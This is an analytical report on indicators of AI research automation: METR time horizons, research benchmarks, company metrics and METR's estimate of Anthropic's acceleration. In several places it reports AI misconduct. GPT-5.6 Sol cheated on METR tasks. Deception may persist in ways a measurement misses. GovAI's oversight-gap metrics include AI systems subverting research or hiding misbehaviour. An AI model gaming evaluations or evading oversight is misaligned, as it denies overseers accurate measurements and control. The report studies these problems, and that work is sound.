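The best evidence from a field where results are slow to check is Anthropic's protein-design experiment of August 2026. Two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, designed binders, small proteins that latch onto a chosen target protein. Many medicines work this way. Anthropic gave the models detailed instructions, tools and computing power, but no further scientific guidance. Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 designs, and 354 of them worked, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets. The success rate was about 27%, compared with the usual 10 to 15%.

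Claude did this without serial experimentation, finishing the designs before any laboratory results came back. It could do so by operating specialised models that biologists had already built to predict how proteins fold and bind. In effect, the field had collected the last-mile data and built a useful simulator. The result is strong evidence that general AI can take over expert work in a well-prepared field, but weak evidence about what it can do in fields without such tools.

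The overall process also speeds up less than the design step does. Claude's sessions lasted 24 or 48 hours, whereas a specialist needs weeks or months per target, but laboratory tests still take weeks. If design used to take four weeks and testing takes three, cutting design to two days shortens the cycle from 49 days to 23, making it about 2.1 times as fast. Even instant design would make it only 2.3 times as fast. A binder is also only the first step towards a drug.

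The project with Ginkgo tested learning from real experiments more directly. The best recipe cut the cost of the protein from the previous record of $698 a gram to $422, a drop of about 40%. But it is hard to say how much of this GPT-5 achieved. Performance jumped in the fourth round, after the team gave the model internet access and the paper describing the previous record, and also improved the DNA and cell extract. Smith and colleagues do report that GPT-5 had suggested several of that paper's important ingredients before seeing it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and that people had to help with protocols and reagents.

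AI systems also propose ideas that hold up in early tests. Gary Peltz at Stanford chose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Google's Co-Scientist chose three. Google DeepMind reports that two of Co-Scientist's drugs helped in tests on human liver cells, and neither of Peltz's did. Five drugs are too few to show that the system chooses better than Peltz, and most of the work of turning a promising drug into a treatment comes after such tests.

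Claims of independent discovery need particular care. In September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported that Claude had found the system in DNA data with only high-level direction from scientists. Nobody yet knows what the enzymes do. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that a University of Copenhagen scientist then said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the find matched the team's work. If Claude drew on that work, the discovery would be much weaker evidence of what AI can do in a new field.

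### What a lag would give policymakers

If the systems that automate AI research need a lot of new data or many slow experiments before they can do other kinds of work, their effects outside AI companies will come later than their effects inside. Toner and colleagues write that this lag could leave time for policy interventions and other responses by society. Governments could study what the systems do inside the companies and prepare before they transform medicine or manufacturing. But governments would have to know that the lag had begun. If a company kept its progress secret, most of that time could pass before anyone outside the company started to prepare.

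The lag would also vary by field. Evidence from 2026 suggests it would be short in mathematics and software, where an agent can often test an idea in minutes, and much longer in drug development. A government that planned around the pace of biology could be unprepared for cyberattacks.

Without a lag, governments would need to finish preparing before AI research was fully automated. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that full automation could produce far more advanced systems within months. If those systems learned new tasks from little data and could practise in accurate simulations, large effects could appear in many industries at almost the same time. Outsiders might first learn of the acceleration from those effects. The workshop's participants agreed that this kind of strategic surprise was possible.

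Toner and colleagues propose measuring whether sample efficiency improves as AI research becomes more automated, how useful training in simulation is in the real world, and how well automated data collection works. The Ginkgo project is a starting point for the third measure. If a similar project completed several hundred rounds a year instead of 12, with people doing little of the work, policymakers should expect a much shorter lag in that part of biology.

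## Testing whether AI can do AI research

Toner and colleagues want many indicators measured, including sample efficiency. They sort these into broad AI capabilities, benchmarks of AI research tasks, and signs from inside the companies. Outsiders can test capabilities and run benchmarks once they have access to a model. Such tests may also give early warning, since a model can usually do a task some time before a company relies on it. But no test fully reproduces the conditions of real work.

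Toner and colleagues consider three broad capabilities likely prerequisites for highly automated AI research: completing tasks that take people a long time, handling messy tasks, and picking up new facts and skills on the job. When they wrote, only task length had an established measure, METR's time horizon.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them as they work through each task as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours, so one slow attempt matters less than in an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable timings,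 it uses estimates.

An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the chance of success for a task of any length:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%.

Suppose an agent has a time horizon of 12 hours and k is 1. It should succeed at 50% of 12-hour tasks, 80% of 3-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. Someone who needs a success rate of at least 80% could therefore use this agent only for tasks of up to three hours.

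The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks near the horizon, rather than being about 50% on each. METR originally estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

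### The trend up to late 2026

The table shows how METR's estimates have grown. The estimates up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which predates METR's correction of an error in its calculations in March. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
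| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR also tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and found a horizon of at least 16 hours. This was near the top of what its tasks could measure, and METR warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable.

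METR's January figures show the horizon doubling about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. In the table, it grows from one hour to 12 in just under a year, doubling about every hundred days. The faster pace in 2025 does not depend on the estimate for Opus 4.6, which is the most uncertain. Even if that model's true horizon was only 5.3 hours, the doubling time would still be just under five months.

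Early in the year, a post titled *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the recent fast growth to reinforcement learning, which companies had been scaling up from a small share of their computing power and could not keep expanding at that rate for much longer. In November, METR released a new version of its plot with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. This does not quite refute the prediction, because growth with a longer doubling time is still exponential.

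### Why the latest figures are uncertain

METR's January set had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. People had been timed on only five of those 31. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* adds that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. When a model can do nearly all the tasks, METR has very few failures to fit its curve to.

Cheating makes the problem worse. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some tasks. METR estimated its time horizon at about 11 hours if those runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

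Longer tasks would help but are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. By the time METR had the results, a new model might be able to do those tasks too.

The trend is more reliable than any single figure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis from late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human timings, including the times people had failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if all the timings were wrong by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look shorter than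 they are. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

Doubling the time a task takes people may also not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in time horizons in 2023 and 2024 came from this easy stretch. All the models in the table are past it, so it cannot explain the growth in 2025.

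Toner and colleagues expect highly automated AI research to require systems that reliably complete tasks of several months. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, or five doublings from 16 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, AI would reach that length in late 2027, but with only a 50% success rate. On the example curve above, reaching an 80% success rate would take two more doublings, until mid-2028. METR's tasks are also much tidier than a three-month research project, so a model could achieve both success rates on METR's tasks by these dates and still fail at the project.

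### Messy tasks

Toner and colleagues call a task messy if its goal is vague, it depends on a lot of context, it involves other people or changing conditions, or success is hard to measure. People who build tests tend to avoid such tasks. A computer can score thousands of attempts at a clear task at little cost, while an expert may have to read every attempt at a messy one.

METR makes its tasks self-contained so that people and AI agents start with the same information. A two-hour task is what a new employee, rather than someone who had worked on the project for years, could do in two hours. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when automatic checks are used.

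Some newer tests come closer to real work. GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, covers tasks from 44 occupations. Toner and colleagues note that it still gives a model one attempt at each task, so the model never has to revise a draft or find out what a client wants.

Data from workplaces suggest that horizons are much shorter on real work than on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Messiness may not explain all of this difference, because the extrapolated horizons were predicted from models' scores on other benchmarks and may contain errors. But even if those predictions were five times too high, horizons on real work would still be several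 times shorter than on METR's tasks.

### Learning on the job

A new researcher learns which colleagues to ask, which old experiments failed and which parts of the code break easily. Toner and colleagues write that AI systems lack a comparable ability to build up knowledge over time, which researchers call continual learning. A model can use only what it learned in training and what someone gives it for the current task. Time horizons provide little evidence about continual learning, because METR's tasks require no earlier experience of the project.

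ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures one part of this ability. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules by trying things. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. R&D World reports that every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in 2026.

Later that year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, according to MindStudio, and 99.9% with software that kept the model's earlier reasoning available as it played. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed with that software. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize acknowledges that it had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI.

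The result shows that a model can learn unfamiliar rules quickly within a single game. The model was the same in both tests, so the higher score also supports the view that some of AI's failures come from the surrounding software. But a game is short and has fixed rules. A test of continual learning would have to check whether a model is better at its job in the third month than in the first, and why. That would take at least three months, and the company might replace the model before the test ended.

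### The ladder of research benchmarks

Benchmarks for AI research measure the relevant work more directly. Toner and colleagues arrange them as a ladder, in roughly increasing order of difficulty.

| Rung | Work | Benchmarks known to Toner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Coding, debugging, making programs faster, running computing clusters, designing chips | SWE-bench, RE-Bench, PaperBench |
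| Conducting experiments | Setting up experiments, gathering data, analysing it | CORE-Bench and a few others |
| Ideation | Proposing experiments, identifying what the results mean | None |
| Strategy and leadership | Choosing directions, setting priorities, coordinating the work | None |

Engineering has the most benchmarks. In SWE-bench, a model receives a real problem report from a public software project and has to fix the problem by changing the code. It succeeds if the changed program passes the project's tests. By 2026 the best models solved most of the problems in its standard version, so the benchmark was no longer a good way to compare them.

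A passing score also doesn't show that a project would accept the code. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers of such projects rejected half of the changes that had passed, because the code was poor quality or broke the project's conventions. This is a small example of messiness, since the tests checked whether the code worked but not whether it met the maintainers' other standards.

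RE-Bench is closer to AI research. It has seven research engineering tasks, which human experts have also attempted, and it scores the quality of each result rather than just success or failure. METR includes these tasks in its time-horizon set, which Cotra considered nearly saturated by March 2026. In PaperBench, an agent tries to replicate published AI papers and earns credit for each part it gets right. This involves running experiments as well as engineering, so Toner and colleagues' rungs overlap, as they acknowledge.

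"When AI Builds AI" cites CORE-Bench as a test of whether AI can conduct experiments. The benchmark has 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science. An agent gets a paper's code and data, has to get the code running, and then answers questions about the results. Kapoor, who helped create the benchmark, declared it solved in December 2025. Reproducing a result is easier than producing a new one, since the original researchers have already designed the experiment. Stronger evidence comes from the Princeton and CSET team's study of open-ended research, in which agents needed no help with the engineering.

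### Ideas

Choosing good experiments matters especially when computing power is scarce. *TastyBench* explains that a model with strong research taste gets more out of the same number of chips because it picks the right experiments.

Toner and colleagues suggest that a benchmark for ideas could measure whether AI can improve another model's score, such as how well that model predicts text. Karpathy's autoresearch program, which uses five-minute training runs, already works much like this. Such a test is objective and takes little compute, but an agent can do well by trying hundreds of small changes without having a good idea.

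*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the most direct test of research taste so far. It assesses whether AI can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, most of them in answer to questions derived from 93 human proposals. For each question, four experienced researchers scored three proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

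The researchers often disagreed with one another. Their estimated agreement was only 53% before the discussions and rose to 68% afterwards among judgements in which they had strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with estimated agreement of 77%.

A model sees both proposals in a pair and has to pick the one the researchers preferred, so guessing would score 50%. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. Almost all the models Baig and colleagues tested scored within two standard deviations of chance.

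With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5's result might be luck. A model that improved from 60% to 65% would get only four or five more pairs right. The test can show that models are well short of 77%, but it could easily miss a gradual improvement.

Fable 5 also did much worse when both proposals in a pair answered the same question. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score of 60% means it got only about four of the other 18 right, far fewer than it would have by guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models judging such pairs pay too much attention to how well each proposal answers the question. A model could probably learn to avoid that mistake, and Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with people.

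A commenter on *TASTE* objects that neither side had a fair chance. By the commenter's calculation, the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 used little computing power and could not search the web. A deeper limitation is that *TASTE* treats researchers' preferences as the right answers. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the preferred ones may not be the ones that would have worked.

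In *TastyBench*, models read summaries of two papers and predict which one researchers will cite faster. Leading models did badly, but the benchmark's creators suspect that citations are a poor measure of good research. A fashionable paper can attract many citations even if researchers learn little from it.

Published papers are also difficult to use as tests because a model may have read them in training. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* describes a test in which models propose follow-up experiments. One commenter on it suggests checking what a model remembers by giving it only a paper's title and authors. Toner and colleagues foresaw the same problem for any realistic benchmark, since the best material comes from real research projects, which are either secret or already public.

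METR's November tests also covered judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results agree with *TASTE*, though designing an evaluation is very different from comparing two proposals.

Anthropic's test on its own research sessions seems to contradict them, because the best model chose a better next step than the researcher more often than not. But choosing the next step in a project already under way is easier than deciding whether the project is worthwhile, because the existing code and results rule out most of the bad options.

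### Whole research projects

For strategy and leadership, Toner and colleagues imagine a benchmark in which AI carries out a whole research campaign, from the first idea to the conclusions of a series of experiments. Anthropic's experiments with AI agents as alignment researchers come close to this. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe them in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026.

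The agents had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, which anyone can download. The behaviours included deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each behaviour had a measurement that showed the agents whether a method worked. They reduced all ten, and their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

This is stronger evidence of research ability than a score on CORE-Bench, because the agents had to find methods that worked. It is weaker evidence about strategy, because people had already decided which failures mattered and how to measure them, and an agent with a reliable score can keep trying methods until one works. A lower score for deception may mean the model deceives people only in ways the measurement misses. The methods might also fail on the much larger models that companies sell.

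In the study of open-ended research, agents had a question but no score to improve, and they made no substantial progress in six days. Together, the two experiments suggest that the progress of today's agents depends more on having a good measure of success than on the length of the project. Neither tested whether AI can choose the question, the main job of a research leader.

### Whether fast progress up the ladder predicts reaching the top

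Toner and colleagues warn that tests of ideas and strategy may show little progress until shortly before full automation. As a partial workaround, they suggest tracking how quickly AI moves from mastering one skill to the next. If AI took two years to master engineering and one more to master experiments, for instance, it might master ideas within months.

This kind of forecast needs a scale that measures how far apart levels of ability are. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. A small rise in a score could reflect a huge gain in ability or hardly any. The same objection applies to the rungs, because nobody knows whether the step from coding to running experiments is smaller than the step from running experiments to having good ideas.

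Another reason to doubt the forecast is that, according to sceptics, AI has advanced fastest on easily checked work, which suits reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

Low scores are poor evidence that success is far away. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 62.7% within a year, even though its creators had expected part of the gap to last. Models might improve just as suddenly at judging ideas if companies found a good way to train them for it. For example, companies could train a model to predict the results of thousands of cheap experiments, which would provide checkable answers for at least some research judgements.

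Progress in engineering therefore supports a fairly confident forecast about research with a clear score, even when a project takes weeks, but only a weak forecast about deciding what to study. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure, so that forecast may not become much firmer soon. Better evidence would come from a version of *TASTE* with several hundred pairs, or from METR's staff starting to use evaluations that an AI system had designed.

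## Signs of automation inside AI companies

Toner and colleagues' third group of indicators covers changes in how people work inside frontier AI companies. A similar change at METR would be its staff starting to use evaluations that an AI system had designed. Unlike benchmarks, these indicators reflect real use, but most of them show a change only after it has happened. Companies may also be reluctant to share the data, and may collect it in ways too different to compare.

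### The seven company indicators

Toner and colleagues marked the indicators that seemed especially valuable and those that seemed especially feasible to collect right away.

| Indicator | Especially valuable | Easy to collect |
|---|---|---|
| How the company divides its research spending | No | No |
| Whom it hires and lays off | No | No |
| Size and sophistication of the tasks it delegates to AI | Yes | No |
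| Which tasks AI research involves | No | No |
| Gap between its internal and released models | No | Yes |
| Measured pace of AI research progress | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers' impressions | Yes | Yes |

A company that trusts its AI agents will probably spend more on running them. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing the computing power used for experiments designed mainly by people with that used for experiments designed mainly by AI. The ratio would show how much managers trust AI's research taste. Total spending on chips would be a poor substitute because it also rises when a company prepares a larger training run. To calculate the ratio, someone would still have to decide how to classify an experiment that a researcher suggested and an agent then changed several times.

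Changes in hiring are hard to interpret and may come too late to be useful. A company that lays off junior engineers while recruiting scientists may expect AI to take over engineering soon, or it may just be short of money. Toner and colleagues warn that if automation moves fast, AI could sideline employees before hiring patterns change. In her analysis of Anthropic in late 2026, Cotra assumes that the human workforce was still growing at roughly its old rate. If so, someone who watched only hiring would have missed the acceleration that METR found there.

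Toner and colleagues propose tracking delegated tasks by measuring how often people review or correct AI's work, and for what share of improvements AI would deserve to be first author. OpenAI's success rates for delegated research tasks come closest to these measures. Naam compared those rates with a forecast based on METR's time horizons, which implied that by September AI should have an 80% chance of completing 26.7-hour tasks. The forecast length was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work, which was about 12 minutes.

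Success rates can also fall while AI becomes more useful. Suppose researchers delegate 100 easy tasks and agents complete 90. Six months later, better agents complete 95 of 100 similar tasks, so the researchers also delegate 100 hard ones, of which the agents complete 40. The overall success rate drops from 90% to 68%, even though the agents now complete 135 tasks instead of 90. Comparing success rates on tasks of equal length helps, but researchers may also start delegating messier tasks of the same length.

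If people keep taking on new kinds of work that AI can't do, that supports the expanding-pie model. To find out, the company would have to record how researchers spend their time over several generations of models, because a new task might disappear when the next model arrives.

The gap between internal and released models may widen because of competition and scarce chips, as Field and colleagues' participants suggested, or simply because safety testing takes longer. Researchers' impressions are easy to collect, but METR's trial of software developers showed how wrong people can be about the time AI saves them. Toner and colleagues expect impressions to be more useful for learning which parts of research still need people.

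### Measuring algorithmic progress

As an example of measuring the pace of research, Toner and colleagues cite changes in the computing power a company needs to reach a fixed training loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each fragment, the model assigns a probability p to the fragment that actually comes next:

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

If the model gives the correct fragment a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity.

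Suppose last year's methods needed 8 × 10^25 calculations to reach a certain loss, and this year's need 2 × 10^25. The improvement is equivalent to having four times as much computing power, so researchers call it a "compute multiplier" of 4. A company that gains a multiplier of 4 every year is progressing at a steady exponential rate. At twice that rate, it would make two fourfold gains a year, for a multiplier of 16.

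Companies rarely publish such data. In November 2026 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki released the company's loss trend since GPT-3.5, and on 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied with Anthropic's own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after initial training. But loss leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, so a company could make its models much better at research with little change in its loss curve.

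Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 calculations, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. An outsider who relies on those estimates will give too much credit to chips and too little to better methods. Still, methods can dominate progress without improving any faster than before. Detecting an acceleration requires comparing how fast methods improved in different years, and explaining it requires finding out how much of the work AI did.

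### GovAI's metrics

GovAI published a longer list of metrics in March 2026. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes more than a dozen. Some overlap with CSET's, including staff surveys, the number of researchers and the distribution of computing power. Another is capital's share of research spending. If a company spends $300 million on research staff and $700 million on chips and other capital, that share is 70%. It should rise if agents running on chips do work that would otherwise have required more staff, though cheaper labour or a large purchase of chips would also raise it.

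Their main addition is a set of metrics for oversight, meaning people's ability to understand AI research and exercise informed control over it. They define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Suppose agents produce 1,000 changes a week that need careful review, and people carefully review 600. The gap is 400 changes. If AI tools later help people review 1,500 a week but the agents now produce 3,000, the gap grows to 1,500, though a company that reported only the number of reviews would seem to be improving.

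The paper proposes several ways to detect such a gap:

- how much the company uses AI for high-stakes decisions
- how researchers divide their time
- what AI systems have permission to do
- how often AI systems subvert the research process
- how many defects in AI's work slipped past reviewers, according to later checks

Chan and colleagues consider time records, permission lists and data on high-stakes decisions the most feasible starting points, while the later checks would take the most effort. They recommend combining metrics, because each has weaknesses that others can offset. For example, greater use of AI in important decisions would be much more worrying if AI's work also contained more defects.

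They also want companies to measure safety research separately from capabilities research. Safety research may be harder to accelerate because safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. If AI doubled the speed of safety research but made capabilities research four times as fast, a single average would hide the gap between them.

Some of these metrics are too sensitive to publish for each company. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for the distribution of computing power, capital's share of spending, high-stakes decisions and subversion incidents, and perhaps release only industry-wide totals. Outside researchers could already estimate staff numbers and computing power from public sources. Those estimates are useful, but they are weak evidence of how much of the research AI does.

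### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the fullest test of the company indicators so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

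METR had far more access than outsiders normally get. The data included scores for unreleased models, details of initial training and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI sped up its work, and forecasts for a future model. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or to the unreleased models. METR therefore relied largely on Anthropic's own measurements.

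METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is, by finding the values that best fit all the known scores. Its basic formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Capability values are comparable even between models tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks.

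The formula also shows why easy benchmarks are a problem. With *a* set at 0.1 for illustration, raising a model from 0 to 10 points above a benchmark's difficulty increases its score from 50% to 73%. Raising it from 40 to 50 points above increases its score only from 98.2% to 99.3%. Small errors in scores near the top can therefore produce large errors in estimated capability. METR acknowledges that models are increasingly close to the top of Anthropic's benchmarks. Anthropic's index also includes many unpublished internal tests, so outsiders cannot recalculate it.

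### How large the acceleration is

METR compared growth on the index since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

| Analysis | Recent growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
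| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The main estimate means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two at the earlier pace. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within the chosen method. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 better shows how much the answer depends on METR's choices, and its lower end would mean hardly any acceleration.

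METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's own trend may be the better guide. The lower figure would also make sense if Anthropic had been catching up with its competitors, since a company can catch up without the frontier as a whole moving twice as fast.

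Including unreleased models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). With public models alone, someone could argue that capabilities jumped once, when Anthropic developed Mythos, and otherwise grew at the old rate. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule out this explanation. This is the strongest support so far for CSET's interest in the internal-release gap.

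dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different trend lines and reached a milder conclusion. A jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the data well. Forecasters should care about the difference. A one-off jump raises the level of capabilities but not their later growth, so extending a line drawn through it would predict too much.

The recent trend on METR's graph is about 29 index points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If a company's best internal model is three months ahead of its public one, that lead is about 4 points at the earlier rate and about 7 at the recent rate. Reporting the gap only in months would hide most of this change.

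METR's result was higher than some informed people had expected. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the CSET report, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had given an estimate of at least 1.5 a few weeks earlier. An estimate near 2 is evidence for the fast view, because a forecaster had committed to a lower figure beforehand. That evidence would be much weaker if the true value were closer to the 1.4 that METR found when it included all developers.

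The index also consists of well-specified tasks. Naam finds that between June and October, the length of research tasks that OpenAI's agents could reliably complete grew much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts predicted. His figures come from a different company, so they don't contradict METR's, but they suggest that a doubling on benchmarks may produce a smaller change in messy work.

### What caused the acceleration

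More training compute should accelerate progress only if compute grows at a faster rate than before. A company that triples its compute every year should get about the same boost each year. More compute would normally be the obvious explanation for faster progress, but METR, which had Anthropic's internal figures for training compute, is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration. Kaplan's figures for the 2026 models fit this conclusion, since they show that Anthropic could advance the frontier without enormous training runs.

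METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. As Cotra points out, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so readers cannot assess them. Ruling out training compute eliminates one alternative explanation but is not enough to support the 80% estimate.

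If growth rose to 1.9 times the earlier rate and AI caused 80% of the increase, as guessed, then AI alone raised it to about 1.7 times. If growth rose only to 1.4 times the earlier rate, AI alone raised it to about 1.3 times, the top of Greenblatt's range. The uncertainty about the size of the acceleration therefore matters as much as the uncertainty about its cause.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's guess gives AI too much credit, because AI makes it worthwhile to spend more on computing power for experiments. This is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. He uses a model from Greenblatt:

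software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is research labour, including AI's, and C is computing power for research. Suppose AI makes labour four times as productive and the company responds by giving its researchers four times as much computing power. Progress then becomes four times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the speedup and computing power for 45%. AI's share of the total is then 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%.

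The result depends on how much extra computing power Anthropic found. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a company may not be able to quadruple its supply whenever its researchers could use more. If labour became four times as productive but computing power for research only doubled, AI would account for 71% of the combined effect of the two, and 57% of the total acceleration.

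If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made them more useful, then neither effect would have happened without AI, and METR's 80% could still be right about the ultimate cause. But Tadepalli's split is more useful for predicting what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing. AI alone would then sustain a much smaller acceleration.

### How much faster the researchers work

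A doubling of progress suggests a much larger speed-up for researchers, because they supply only some of its inputs. Cotra works this out in steps. Capabilities grow through both better methods and more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to provide the whole increase. Let c be the share of the earlier growth that came from training compute. To double the total, progress in methods has to speed up by:

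(2 − c) / (1 − c)

If c is one third, methods have to improve 2.5 times as fast, and if c is one half, 3 times as fast. These figures match Cotra's initial estimate of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has dominated, which suggests a figure towards the lower end. If c were only one fifth, methods would have to improve 2.25 times as fast.

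Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter equally, so that progress in methods depends on the square root of labour. Progress that is 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough final figure is 10, which she compares to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

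This calculation depends heavily on the question Tadepalli raises about chips. If Anthropic increased its research computing power in step with its AI labour, the necessary speed-up would be only 2 to 3 times, instead of 4 to 9, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. METR's finding therefore does not show that researchers work ten times as fast.

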